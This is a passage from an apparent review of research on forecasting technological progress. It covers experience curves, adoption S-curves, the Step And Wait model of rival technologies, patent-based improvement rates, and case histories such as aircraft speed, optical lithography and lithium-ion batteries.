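Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect that technologies that improve faster would also have noisier costs. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations. Changes of paradigm might also contribute, since a jump to a cheaper process raises both the average rate of improvement and the scatter around it. If fields with several rival approaches also tend to improve faster, their costs will be noisier for that reason alone.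 A comparison of single-approach and many-approach fields therefore has to allow for the rate of improvement, or errors that come with rapid progress may be wrongly attributed to competition.

### Does knowing production help?

Anyone using Wright's law to forecast a date must also forecast production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, avoided this by using the production that actually followed. They ran hindcasts on 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production did not grow. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly better than Moore's law, mainly at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts.

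Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, and Moore's law, which predicts it from time, tend to give similar forecasts because cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production. In primary aluminium, the yearly growth of production had a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for cumulative production. When cumulative production grows this steadily, it adds hardly any information beyond the date. For solar modules the two laws gave almost identical forecasts, with the logarithm of the price falling by 0.1209 a year under Wright's law and 0.1213 under Moore's.

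Some of the fitted exponents also suggest that Wright's law only reflected a time trend. The American milk series, which tracks performance rather than cost, improved by about 2% a year while cumulative output grew by less than 1% a year. Fitting Wright's law to it implies a sixfold improvement for every doubling of cumulative output, and it is hard to believe that producing more milk caused so large an effect.

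Lafond, Bailey and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Alberth that found a much wider gap between the two laws, with experience curves far outperforming a time trend. The results are not directly comparable with theirs because Alberth measured the horizon in doublings of production instead of years and used a different statistical model.

The two laws' forecasts diverge when production changes pace, as it would if one approach took production away from another. The database contains almost no such cases. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely falls much in their series, and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues kept only technologies whose production grew. So these hindcasts can't show whether Wright's law would help when rivals displace each other, which is where it should, in theory, be most likely to help. It might also fail there, because a young rival may improve a lot before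 anyone produces it commercially. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee showing that technologies can do this.

In 2022 Way, Farmer and others used methods of this kind, backtested on about fifty technologies, to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. They concluded that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping the present energy system. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews this and other work from a decade of research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Farmer co-wrote all the hindcasts described so far, and they draw mostly on one database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

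### Which technologies are in the sample

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly. The 13 included crude oil, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year. Not all 13 would have been hard to forecast, since they also included refined cane sugar, one of Nagy and colleagues' easiest cases.

This filter uses the whole record. Someone forecasting halfway through a series, while costs were falling, could not have known whether the fall would still be significant at the end. The filter tends to remove technologies that improve for a while and then stall, which are the ones that make trend forecasts too optimistic. The optimism at long horizons would probably have been larger if Farmer and Lafond had kept all 66 technologies.

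The database was already selective in other ways. Its compilers took what they could find in published sources, and Lafond, Bailey and colleagues warn that this creates a strong sample bias. Presumably few people publish cost curves for a technology that nobody went on to make. Nagy and colleagues also required each series to keep the same functional unit throughout, which is sensible because costs per unit mean little if the unit changes. But such a rule tends to exclude cases where a new paradigm changes what engineers try to improve, as solid-state electronics did when heat loss became less important.

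A few long series dominate the sample, because a series of T years supplies (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts when the drift is estimated from five changes. The milk series, with 79 years, supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, or a third, while DNA sequencing, with 13 years, supplies 28. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. Equal weighting does not make up for the small number of technologies with long series, though. By the lengths of the series in their table, 26 technologies have enough data for a ten-year forecast and only nine for a twenty-year one. Of the 121 forecasts at twenty years, 54 are for milk.

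Paradigm changes should be easiest to detect at a horizon of twenty years, but there is very little data at that horizon. The twenty-year errors come from milk, transistors, memory chips, solar modules, concentrating solar power, geothermal electricity, polystyrene and two metals. Farmer and Lafond's claim about breaks is therefore well supported at five or ten years but only weakly supported at twenty.

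A single series can also cover more than one paradigm. Photovoltaic modules come in crystalline silicon and thin-film versions, but the database has one price series for both. The DNA sequencing series spans the replacement of one generation of machines by another. It had the fastest improvement of the 53 technologies and also the most noise, with a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83. A successful trend forecast for a pooled series like these shows that the frontier, or the market average, can stay near its trend while the underlying technology changes. This is useful evidence about the size of the shifts in drift, which mattered more than their frequency in the previous section, but it is not evidence that anyone could have forecast the individual approaches.

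Even the frontier may depart from its trend over longer periods. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less. If so, a forecast that extended an early computing trend for a century would have been too low.

Dividing each error by K also removes part of rivalry's effect on forecast accuracy. If rivalry makes costs vary more from year to year, K and the errors both grow, and their ratio stays about the same. The method would then appear to work equally well for this field and for a calm one, because the pooled test only compares the errors with the size implied by each technology's own noise. The test could detect rivalry only if rivalry caused errors larger than that, for example through a lasting change of drift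 soon after a quiet period.

Testing the effect of rivalry directly would require knowing, for each series, how many approaches were competing when each forecast began. None of these studies includes that count, and adding it would still leave a small sample, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. INET Oxford, the same institute, is starting a programme to collect data on energy technologies and on the performance and spread of AI, and Our World in Data will host the data. The most useful addition for this question would be separate series for each approach within a field, including those that lost.

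### Adoption curves and their ceilings

Costs can fall exponentially for decades, but adoption has to level off, so extrapolating its growth eventually overshoots. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy, which had grown by 42.5% a year for thirty years, would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that growth continued. They presented this as a simple extrapolation without error bars. With 2027 a few weeks away, solar supplies far less than that.

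The usual remedy is an S-curve, which Tsai and colleagues found to be the most common shape in the forecasting studies they reviewed. But a fitted S-curve tends to have the opposite fault and underestimate the ceiling. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 logistic curves with known ceilings and modest random noise, and fitted each using only its early years. When adoption had reached 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate was only about 40% of that ceiling. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve.

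A low ceiling with slightly faster growth fits the first years of data about as well as a high ceiling, and in these simulations the fitted ceiling was usually too low. If the estimated ceiling is 40% of the real one, a technology at 5% of its real potential appears to be at 12.5% of its potential. The fitted curve therefore reaches its point of fastest growth about three years too early, and the forecast follows the true path only until adoption reaches about 20%.

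The more common fitting method, non-linear least squares, had a smaller median bias but was far less reliable. Half of its estimated ceilings at the 5% stage lay between 0.2 and 20 times the true value. Noise in a few data points can make this method's forecast for a young technology pessimistic or far too optimistic.

Wagenvoort's correction relies on estimates of the growth rate and noise being nearly unbiased. He simulates many curves with these estimates, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short at the same stage, and scales up the original ceiling estimate to compensate. If the simulated ceilings average 0.4 of the true one, he multiplies the estimate by 2.5. The method needs moderate noise and a fair amount of data, and it assumes that the noise takes a particular form. It suggests that solar power and electric cars will keep growing for longer than standard fits imply.

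This bias matters most when a young approach is competing with an established one. A forecaster who fits a curve to each will tend to underestimate the newer approach's eventual market, and will judge the established approach to be safer than it is. The error would look like a failure to foresee a paradigm change, but its cause is statistical.

Pooling experience from many technologies can reduce the problem. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, compiled 120 adoption curves, from canals to mobile phones, and found that one slightly asymmetric shape fits them well. Wagenvoort's thesis gives it as

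dQ/dt = kQ[1 − (Q/L)^β]

where Q is adoption, L the ceiling, k the early growth rate and β about 2/3. With β = 1 this would be the logistic curve. With β = 2/3 growth peaks slightly earlier, at about 46% of the ceiling. Using the shared shape and the record of past technologies, Wagenvoort and colleagues could forecast from the 5% stage, decades ahead, and typically come within a factor of two.

That is a large improvement on fitting each curve alone, but the ranges are still wide. The median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90% range of 18 to 290. An earlier version of the forecast, in Wagenvoort's thesis, had a similar median and a range of 13 to 470. For wind, the range is 4 to 17.

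All 120 technologies in Wagenvoort's thesis are mature. Wagenvoort kept only series that covered a complete S-curve and cut off the years of decline at the end. A technology that a rival displaced while it was still growing quickly may never have completed a curve, and would then be missing from the sample. The factor of two therefore describes technologies that matured, and a forecaster at the 5% stage does not know whether a new technology will be one of them. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, regards S-curves as empirical regularities rather than universal laws, and warns that careless use can make a contested and uncertain process look inevitable.

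## A study that counts competing technologies

The cost hindcasts do not include the number of competing approaches, but Sood and colleagues recorded it for 25 technologies in six markets: outdoor lighting, computer monitors, desktop memory, desktop printers, data transfer and car batteries.

The study's definition of a technology comes from a 2005 article by Sood and Tellis in the *Journal of Marketing*, which defines it as a platform based on its own scientific principle. This is close to what Dosi calls a paradigm. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2010), for example, Sood and Tellis treat incandescent, fluorescent and LED lamps as three technologies, and large and compact fluorescent bulbs as two designs within one technology.

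For each technology and year, Sood and colleagues looked up the best performance of any product on sale, using the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps or energy per kilogram for batteries. They found usable records for 804 of 901 technology-years. Plotted over time, the records look like staircases because the best product often stays the same for years.

### The Step And Wait model

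The Step And Wait model treats performance as flat between sudden steps. It predicts the size of the next step and the wait before it separately. Step sizes are on a logarithmic scale, so a step of 0.35 is a 42% improvement. The long-run drift is the average step divided by the average wait. Magnetic storage, with a step of 0.35 every 1.25 years, improves by about 0.28 a year, while incandescent lamps, with a step of 0.11 every 19.7 years, improve by about 0.006 a year.

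Both parts use a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. The expected step is

J = M · a · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where M is the same for every technology, a is the technology's own typical step size, and the x's are circumstances that may change the step, including the number of competing technologies. The expected wait has the same form, with a shape parameter K in place of M.

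A young technology has few steps from which to estimate a, so the model borrows from the others. Leaving out the x's, the prediction for the next step is

M(B + S) / (Mn + A − 1)

where n is the number of steps so far, S is their sum, and A and B describe how typical step sizes vary across all technologies. Suppose M = 1, A = 3 and B = 1 (invented values). A technology with no history gets the general average, 0.5. One that has taken four steps of 0.2 gets 0.3, and with a longer history the prediction moves closer to 0.2. This lets the model forecast a technology that has only just appeared, which an ordinary trend line cannot do.

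Sood and colleagues estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed steps and waits most probable. The calculation splits into two separate problems, one for steps and one for waits.

### Divided resources or a competitive spur

Sood and colleagues set out two opposite hypotheses about competing technologies. Under the first, the technologies split a supply of money, researchers and laboratories that is roughly fixed in the short run. Firms under pressure may also avoid risky product improvements and concentrate on cutting costs. Steps should then be smaller and the waits between them longer.

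On the second view, competition spurs progress. Each technology has supporters whose reputations depend on it, and they work harder when a rival appears. A breakthrough in one place can also create problems elsewhere that call for more innovation, as when high-speed steel for cutting tools led engineers to build sturdier machines to drive them. Firms may also enter a market because improvement there is easy. If this view is right, improvements should be larger and come sooner after one another when technologies compete.

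The estimates favour divided resources. The table gives t-values in brackets, each of which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

| Variable | Effect on step size | Effect on waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 0.19 (39.7) | −0.12 (−247.3) |
| Order of entry into the market | −0.31 (−8.0) | −0.05 (−1.3) |
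| Number of competing technologies | −0.11 (−3.0) | 0.42 (12.4) |
| Number of past steps | −0.01 (−1.3) | −0.06 (−6.4) |
| Average past wait | 0.08 (3.4) | −0.003 (−0.1) |

The coefficients are inside an exponential, so one more unit of competition multiplies the step by e^−0.11 = 0.90 and the wait by e^0.42 = 1.52. Drift falls by 41%, mostly because the waits are longer.

The 41% could apply to more or less than one extra rival, because Sood and colleagues presumably rescaled their variables before fitting. Without rescaling, a technology introduced a century later than another would take steps e^19, or about 180 million, times as large. The direction of the effect is therefore clearer than its size.

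The t-values probably exaggerate the precision too. All the technologies in a market face the same set of rivals, and that set changes only when a technology enters or leaves. With 25 technologies in six markets, there were 19 entries in total after the first in each market, so the study has much less evidence than 804 independent observations would provide. Technologies from the same market also tended to have similar steps and waits.

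Separating cause from effect is a more serious difficulty. Older technologies often survive alongside newer ones, so the number of rivals mostly rises as each technology ages. A technology that is running into its physical limits will have longer waits between steps just when it has more rivals, even if they took none of its research money. A stalled technology may also attract rivals. Sood and colleagues allow for the year of introduction and the number of past steps, which helps somewhat, but without data on research spending they could not check whether money moved to rivals.

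The result doesn't quite match their theory of paradigms either. They expected large steps and long waits where no paradigm dominates. Waits were longer when there were more rivals, but the steps were smaller.

### The five-year forecast test

Sood and colleagues also compared the model's forecasts with those of eight alternatives. They held back the last five years of data, fitted each model to the rest, and started every forecast from the last known value. The error is the absolute difference between forecast and actual performance on the logarithmic scale, averaged over the five years. The table shows the median error across technologies for four of the models.

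| Model | Without extra variables | With extra variables |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

An error of 0.45 means being off by a factor of 1.57, and an error of 0.24 means a factor of 1.27. So for the typical technology, forecasting no improvement over five years was much more accurate than extending the exponential trend. Step And Wait did only slightly better than the no-change forecast until it used the extra variables, which include the number of rivals. As a percentage of actual performance, however, its error was larger with the extra variables (7%) than without them (5%), and the no-change forecast's error was 6%.

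This result may differ from the hindcasts on cost data, where exponential trends did well, partly because the two groups measured error differently. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of jumping by 1.0 in the next five years and otherwise stays where it is. The trend forecast is 0.3. Its average absolute error is 0.42, against 0.30 for a forecast of no change, but its average squared error is 0.21, against 0.30 for no change. Farmer and Lafond used squared errors, which penalise large misses heavily and favour the trend. Sood and colleagues used the median of absolute errors, which favours the forecast that is right when no jump occurs.

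The errors for individual technologies support this explanation. With the extra variables, the median error is 0.13 for Step And Wait and 0.30 for the exponential trend, but the mean errors are nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.42. Step And Wait had an error of zero for five technologies, including arc-discharge lamps and optical storage, which apparently stood still as it predicted. Its four largest errors were for LED lamps, magneto-optical storage, laser printers and fibre optics, and the exponential trend was more accurate for all four. Step And Wait is good at predicting when a technology will stand still, but it does little to prevent large errors when a technology changes unexpectedly.

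All the test data came from 2005 to 2009, a period that included a financial crisis. The models might have ranked differently over another five years.

### Do more rivals mean larger errors?

Sood and colleagues' published figures allow a rough comparison of forecast errors in markets with few and many rivals, though the researchers did not make this comparison themselves. The table averages the errors and drifts they list for each technology. The errors come from the models with the extra variables.

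| Market | Technologies | Average drift per year | Error, exponential trend | Error, Step And Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor lighting | 5 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Car batteries | 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Monitors | 5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Desktop memory | 5 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Printers | 4 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Data transfer | 3 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

The error was not clearly related to the number of competing technologies. For the exponential trend, the average error was 0.38 in markets with five technologies, 0.60 in the one with four and 0.41 in those with three. The error was more closely related to the rate of improvement, and markets that improved faster generally had larger errors. Lighting is an exception because of LEDs, and without them its error falls to 0.09. Farmer and Lafond likewise found that costs that fall faster are noisier. Six markets with three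 to five technologies each are far too few to rule out an effect of competition, but there is no sign of a large one in the data.

Slower progress is also different from less predictable progress. Let J be the average step and T the average wait. Over a long horizon of τ years, and if steps and waits are independent, the Step And Wait model implies

expected gain = τ · J/T

variance of the gain ≈ τ · (J²/T) · (1/M + 1/K)

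M and K do not depend on the number of rivals, so when one more unit of competition cuts J by 10% and lengthens T by 52%, the standard deviation of the gain falls by 27%. The forecaster's logarithmic error shrinks because performance that seldom changes is easy to forecast. But drift falls further, by 41%, so the error in dates rises by about 23%. If the estimates are right, more rivals make it easier to forecast how well a technology will perform in a given year but harder to forecast when it will reach a given level.

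### From single technologies to the frontier

These results all describe individual technologies, and the frontier can behave differently. Suppose a technology with no rivals improves every four years, and each added rival actually lengthens the time between improvements by 52% for every technology. With two technologies, each improves about every six years, so an improvement occurs somewhere in the market every three years on average. With five, each takes more than 21 years to improve, but an improvement still occurs somewhere about every 4.3 years. An improvement to a technology far behind the leader doesn't raise the frontier, but the frontier may still slow much less than the individual technologies do.

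Sood and Tellis studied 36 technologies in seven markets and found that rivals usually coexist and may overtake each other more than once. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years after their introduction. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. A forecaster who extended either trend during that period would have been wrong about the leader at some point. Incandescent lamps continued to dominate sales long after other lamps had outperformed them.

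Sood and Tellis also built a model to predict when a new technology will overtake the dominant one, and report good to high accuracy on cases they had not used to fit it. This is some evidence that overtaking is predictable. They did not test whether it becomes harder to predict as more technologies compete.

There is evidence that whole industries progress faster when rival designs compete. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) describes an "era of ferment" that follows a breakthrough, in which rival designs compete until one becomes dominant. Firms then improve the dominant design in small steps. The paper covers cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. Most of the technical progress in these industries came during eras of ferment.

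Sood and colleagues found a slowdown and Anderson and Tushman found rapid progress, and both can be right. Each technology may improve more slowly as its rivals multiply, while the best of them still improves the industry's performance. The two studies also count different things. Many of Anderson and Tushman's competing designs are versions of the same new technology, which Sood and colleagues would count as one. Rivalry also may not have caused the rapid progress, since a breakthrough creates both the opportunity for progress and the rush of new designs.

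The cycle suggests that a forecast's accuracy depends partly on when it is made. A trend fitted during an era of ferment will probably overestimate progress after a dominant design emerges, and a trend fitted during the quiet period that follows will miss the next breakthrough. Anderson and Tushman also found that dominant designs lag behind the industry's technical frontier, so the best-performing design at a given time is a poor guide to which design will become dominant.

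### Evidence from patents

Patents offer a larger sample. Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sorts them into domains, each serving one function using one body of knowledge, and compares how fast the domains improve.

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, compared 28 technological domains and found no significant correlation between a domain's rate of improvement and its number of patents, their measure of inventive effort (r = 0.33, p = 0.085). If effort matters little, splitting it among rival technologies should do little harm, contrary to the divided-resources hypothesis. But this is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because with only 28 domains the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6.

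Benson and Magee also tested whether domains improve faster when they draw on a wider range of knowledge, measured by citations to patents in other domains. They found no sign of this (r = 0.11, p = 0.57). This tested the diversity of ideas going into one approach, not the number of approaches. The best predictor of improvement was how often other patents cited a domain's patents within three years of publication (r = 0.76).

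The internal structure of a product may affect how fast it improves more than its competitors do. When changing one component forces changes in others, engineers have fewer ways to improve the whole. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, estimated the strength of such interactions in 27 domains by counting keywords in patent texts. Domains with weaker interactions improved faster (r = 0.56, p = 0.002). If this holds generally, the drift after a change of paradigm depends partly on whether the new design has components that are easier to improve separately. An engineer might be able to judge that before there is any trend to measure.

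Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that the centrality of a domain's cited patents in the whole citation network accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used a similar method to estimate rates for 1,757 domains, which hold 97% of US patents. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatment to 228.8% for one kind of network management software, and they depend little on the number of patents in the domain.

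None of these studies, including the one by Sood and colleagues, directly relates forecast error to the number of competing approaches. A researcher might make a first attempt with the data from Singh and colleagues, at least for rates of improvement. Each domain has one function and one knowledge base, so rival approaches to the same function should appear as separate domains that can be counted. But the rates are estimated from citations, and only about 30 domains have long records of measured performance to check forecasts against.

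## Case histories of rival and successive technologies

Without such a test, the best evidence on how rival technologies disrupt forecasts comes from the histories of particular technologies. These also show whether a forecaster was wrong about the frontier, a single paradigm or the winner.

### Aircraft speed and envelope curves

By the 1960s forecasters knew that progress in one technology often levels off and that another then takes over. They used envelope curves to extrapolate across such changes. *New Directions for Forecasting Air Travel Passenger Demand* (Garvett and Taneja, 1974) describes one for the speed of transport, drawn by Robert Ayres, a physicist who published a book on technological forecasting in 1969. Each vehicle has its own curve, and the envelope is the smooth line that touches all of them. In the version that Garvett and Taneja reproduce, the envelope runs from trains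 and cars through propeller aircraft, jets and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets, which nobody had flown.

An envelope forecast assumes that new technologies will keep arriving at about the same pace as before, without predicting which ones. As an invented example, suppose each new kind of engine raises top speed fivefold and a successor arrives every thirty years. The envelope's drift in log speed is then ln 5 / 30, or about 0.054 a year, even though each engine eventually levels off. If no successor arrives, the forecast will be too high by a factor of five after thirty years and 25 after sixty.

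In the early history of flight, extending the propeller-era speed record would have roughly predicted the speed of the first jets. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, covers 1903 to 1976 and lists only one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The British jet Fairey Delta 2 made that jump in 1956, whereas jets had overtaken propellers in the 1940s without one.

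Forecasts from the 1960s did much worse. Garvett and Taneja reproduce one that goes back to a 1967 paper by Ralph Lenz, who had written an early forecasting study for the US Air Force. It is a logistic curve for the speed of American aircraft, with orbital velocity as the ceiling:

speed = 17,400 / (1 + 140 · e^(−0.652x))

Speed is in miles per hour and x is the number of decades since 1920. The table compares it with the official record for jet aircraft.

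| Year | Formula (mph) | Record at the time (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1,540 | 1,526 |
| 1976 | 3,750 | 2,193 |
| 2000 | 9,900 | 2,193 |
| 2020 | 14,400 | 2,193 |

The airspeed record has stood since 1976, and Ammous (2017), in *Slowdown*, notes that the aircraft then in service could no longer reach the records of four decades earlier. Physics did not prevent higher speeds, since the rocket-powered X-15 passed 4,500 miles per hour in 1967, but hardly anyone had a use for such an aircraft.

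The mood of the time encouraged high forecasts. In *Conservatives*, Clauser (1967) complained that engineers were "a conservative lot" who kept imagining natural barriers to progress. Earlier forecasts had been too conservative, as he said, but jet speed records leveled off within a decade.

Lenz's curve did not match actual top travel speeds, though how far off it was, and even in which direction, depends on which vehicles count. If rockets count, the forecast was far too low. Cosmonauts reached orbital speed in 1961, and the formula does not come within 3% of that speed until 2050. Ayres's envelope curve included rockets, but the next increase it projected did not happen. Crews returning from the Moon reached about 25,000 miles per hour in 1969, and nobody has travelled appreciably faster since.

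Airliners departed from the trend even earlier. Lenz had found that transport aircraft reached the speeds of combat aircraft after about six years in the 1920s and eleven in the 1950s. Combat aircraft reached twice the speed of sound in the late 1950s, so this lag implied supersonic airliners by about 1970. Concorde carried passengers at that speed from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only a handful of the aircraft. In *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change forecast that physical limits and costs would keep the civil fleet's average speed for the next fifty years near 500 knots, the speed at which jet airliners already flew in the 1960s.

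In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) gives obstacles more weight than he had before, arguing that periods of fairly predictable improvement alternate with barriers and breakthroughs. He thinks that technically informed people can foresee most major opportunities, but that the exact timing of a breakthrough is very difficult to predict. If so, a forecast based on an envelope curve can be right about what will eventually be possible but decades off on the timing.

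### Optical lithography, whose end kept receding

Chip makers print circuits by projecting the image of a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Narrower lines allow more transistors to fit on a chip. Optical lithography uses visible or ultraviolet light, while its rivals used X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) reports that industry experts had confidently forecast the end of optical lithography since 1977, but it still dominated production when she wrote.

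The experts had a physical argument, which uses two formulas:

smallest line = k₁ · wavelength / NA

depth of focus = k₂ · wavelength / NA²

NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of the size of the lens. The constant k₁ depends on the lens and the resist, and k₂ is 0.5. Depth of focus is how far the wafer's surface can lie above or below the ideal plane before the image blurs. Around 1980 chip makers wanted it to be about three times the width of the smallest line. With k₁ = 1, this means that

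0.5 · wavelength / NA² = 3 · wavelength / NA

The wavelength cancels, so the largest usable numerical aperture (NA) is 0.5/3 = 0.167. That left shorter wavelengths as the only way to print finer lines, and experts put the limit of optical lithography at about 1.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre).

Physics determines the form of these equations, but the numbers that the experts put into them came from industry practice at the time. Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the line width, which raises the largest usable aperture to 0.5. The aperture figure of 0.167 also suited an older machine design that focused light with mirrors. Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made much larger glass lenses than anyone had thought practical. Better resists and process control cut k₁ to 0.8 in production and below 0.5 in research. An aperture of 0.43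 and a k₁ of 0.5 reduce the smallest line by a factor of about 5, from 1.4 microns to 0.27, with no change of wavelength.

By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected optical lithography to be replaced in leading-edge production within three to four years. Griff Resor, writing in the trade press, describes a later industry roadmap that repeated the mistake, scheduling the end of optical lithography after the 0.13-micron generation and requiring a new method for 0.10 microns. In December 2002 Hogan, in *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?*, still reported a consensus that fundamental changes were coming. The trade blog SemiWiki notes that optical methods went on to make chips of the 14-nanometre generation (whose actual features are larger than 14 nanometres). A successor, extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, entered volume production at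 the end of the 2010s, about four decades after the first forecasts.

Optical lithography's rivals had an advantage in line width, the most closely watched measure. According to the engineer Fabian Pease, electron beams drew lines under 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and 10 nanometres wide three years later. But a beam narrow enough to draw such lines takes too long to cover a wafer. X-ray lithography needed very expensive sources. It also needed masks at the same scale as the finished circuit, whereas optical masks could be five times larger. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-rays. The first X-ray machines aimed at lines of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 optical progress had forced their makers to aim for 0.1 microns.

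The experts therefore greatly underestimated how long one paradigm would last, and they were wrong about which technology would win. Someone who extended the trend in line width, without asking how chip makers would achieve it, would have forecast the frontier more accurately than people who understood the optics.

Henderson warns that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, analysts could have explained the change in hindsight with the same formula and concluded that the physics had made it predictable. Beliefs about limits also affect where firms invest, so forecasting that a technology will stop improving can help make that happen. She cites Clayton Christensen's work on disk drives, in which firms that expected a component to reach its limit moved their resources to competing components.

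### Transistor density and the industry's roadmap

Transistor density is the standard example of one long trajectory. Moore's 1965 forecast covered only ten years and predicted a roughly thousandfold increase, to about 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. Density then stayed close to his revised pace, a doubling every two years, for about four decades.

There was a good deal of rivalry behind that smooth trend. Changes in the machines that printed circuit lines, such as the move from mirror optics to large lenses, each upset the rankings of the firms that made them. In the late 1960s the best machines printed lines 10 to 15 microns wide, and by 1994 the lines were well under a micron. That reduction alone allows more than a hundred times as many transistors in the same area. The trend lasted because lenses, wavelengths, resists and process control all contributed, and gains in one made up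 for slow progress in another.

Planning may also have helped sustain the trend. US chip makers began to publish a joint roadmap in the early 1990s, and it became international at the end of the decade. It listed what each coming generation of chips would require, so that the makers of lenses, resists and masks could prepare for the same date. This addressed a problem that had held back the X-ray machines, which were of little use without matching masks and resists. Firms could also see from the roadmap how fast their competitors intended to move, which may have made Moore's law more self-fulfilling.

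However, the roadmap cannot have started the trend, which was already three decades old. Chip makers did not follow it closely either, and Resor reports that they skipped the planned 0.15-micron generation. The roadmap was least reliable on the choice of method. It listed four candidates to replace optical lithography, and its forecast of when one would be needed was much too early. Planning also did not prevent a slowdown. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company's interval between generations had grown to about two and a half years.

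Hard disks are a partial comparison to Moore's law, because that industry also had one dominant measure and its own "law". Kryder's law, named after a technology chief at Seagate, holds that areal density rises a thousandfold every 10.5 years. Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage doubled every 28 months over the period they studied, or about 23-fold in 10.5 years. Kryder's law may have described a few exceptional years. A shared goal evidently does not guarantee the pace of improvement, and with so few industries to compare, nobody can say how much of the regularity of Moore's law came from planning.

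### Fuel cells, lithium-ion batteries and displays

General Motors spent over a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells, while Tesla unveiled an electric sports car with lithium-ion batteries in 2006 and first delivered it in 2008. General Motors launched a lithium-ion car in December 2010. Sood and colleagues, who describe this case, write that lithium-ion's sudden dominance surprised many firms, and suggest that their Step And Wait model could have helped managers anticipate it.

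Their own estimates make this doubtful. They sort car batteries into galvanic cells, fuel cells and flow cells, so their data group lithium-ion with lead–acid as a galvanic cell and don't treat it as a separate technology. The model's estimates of energy per kilogram are as follows.

| Technology | Average step (log scale) | Average wait (years) | Drift per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galvanic cell | 0.34 | 5.7 | 0.06 |
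| Fuel cell | 0.49 | 2.6 | 0.19 |
| Flow cell | 0.30 | 7.6 | 0.04 |

Fuel cells had three times the drift of galvanic cells, so a manager who extended these trends in 2005 would have become more confident in the fuel cell. The best galvanic cell apparently did not improve during the test years, 2005 to 2009, when lithium-ion cars reached the market. Lithium-ion won for reasons that the measure leaves out, and Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on cost to buyers.

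The mistake was about which technology would win, and General Motors may not have made a bad forecast. A company may reasonably spend a billion dollars on a technology it expects to fail if success would be worth far more, so the spending does not show how likely the company thought success was.

Sony's bet on cathode-ray tubes is a clearer case, because Sony was defending a technology it led. Liquid crystal displays first overtook cathode-ray monitors in resolution in 1996. Sony kept investing in tubes and released a flat-screen version, and tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Samsung, which had backed liquid crystals, became the largest maker of liquid crystal monitors, and Sony later had to form a joint venture with it.

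Sood and colleagues estimate a drift of 0.10 a year for tubes and 0.15 for liquid crystals, so liquid crystals gained about 0.05 a year on average. A typical step in tube resolution was 0.38, enough to undo more than seven years of that gain. Sony could therefore conclude little from liquid crystals first overtaking tubes in 1996. Forecasters could have picked the eventual winner from the long-run trends, but could not have predicted the date of its win to within several years.

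An older technology may also improve faster once a rival threatens it. Henderson cites work by Utterback and Kim on household iceboxes, which improved dramatically when electric refrigerators appeared, and on gas lighting, whose improvement nearly bankrupted Edison's young electricity company. These cases conflict with Sood and colleagues' finding that rivals slow each other down. They may be memorable exceptions, since old technologies that were replaced without such a surge are less likely to be written about.

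### DNA sequencing

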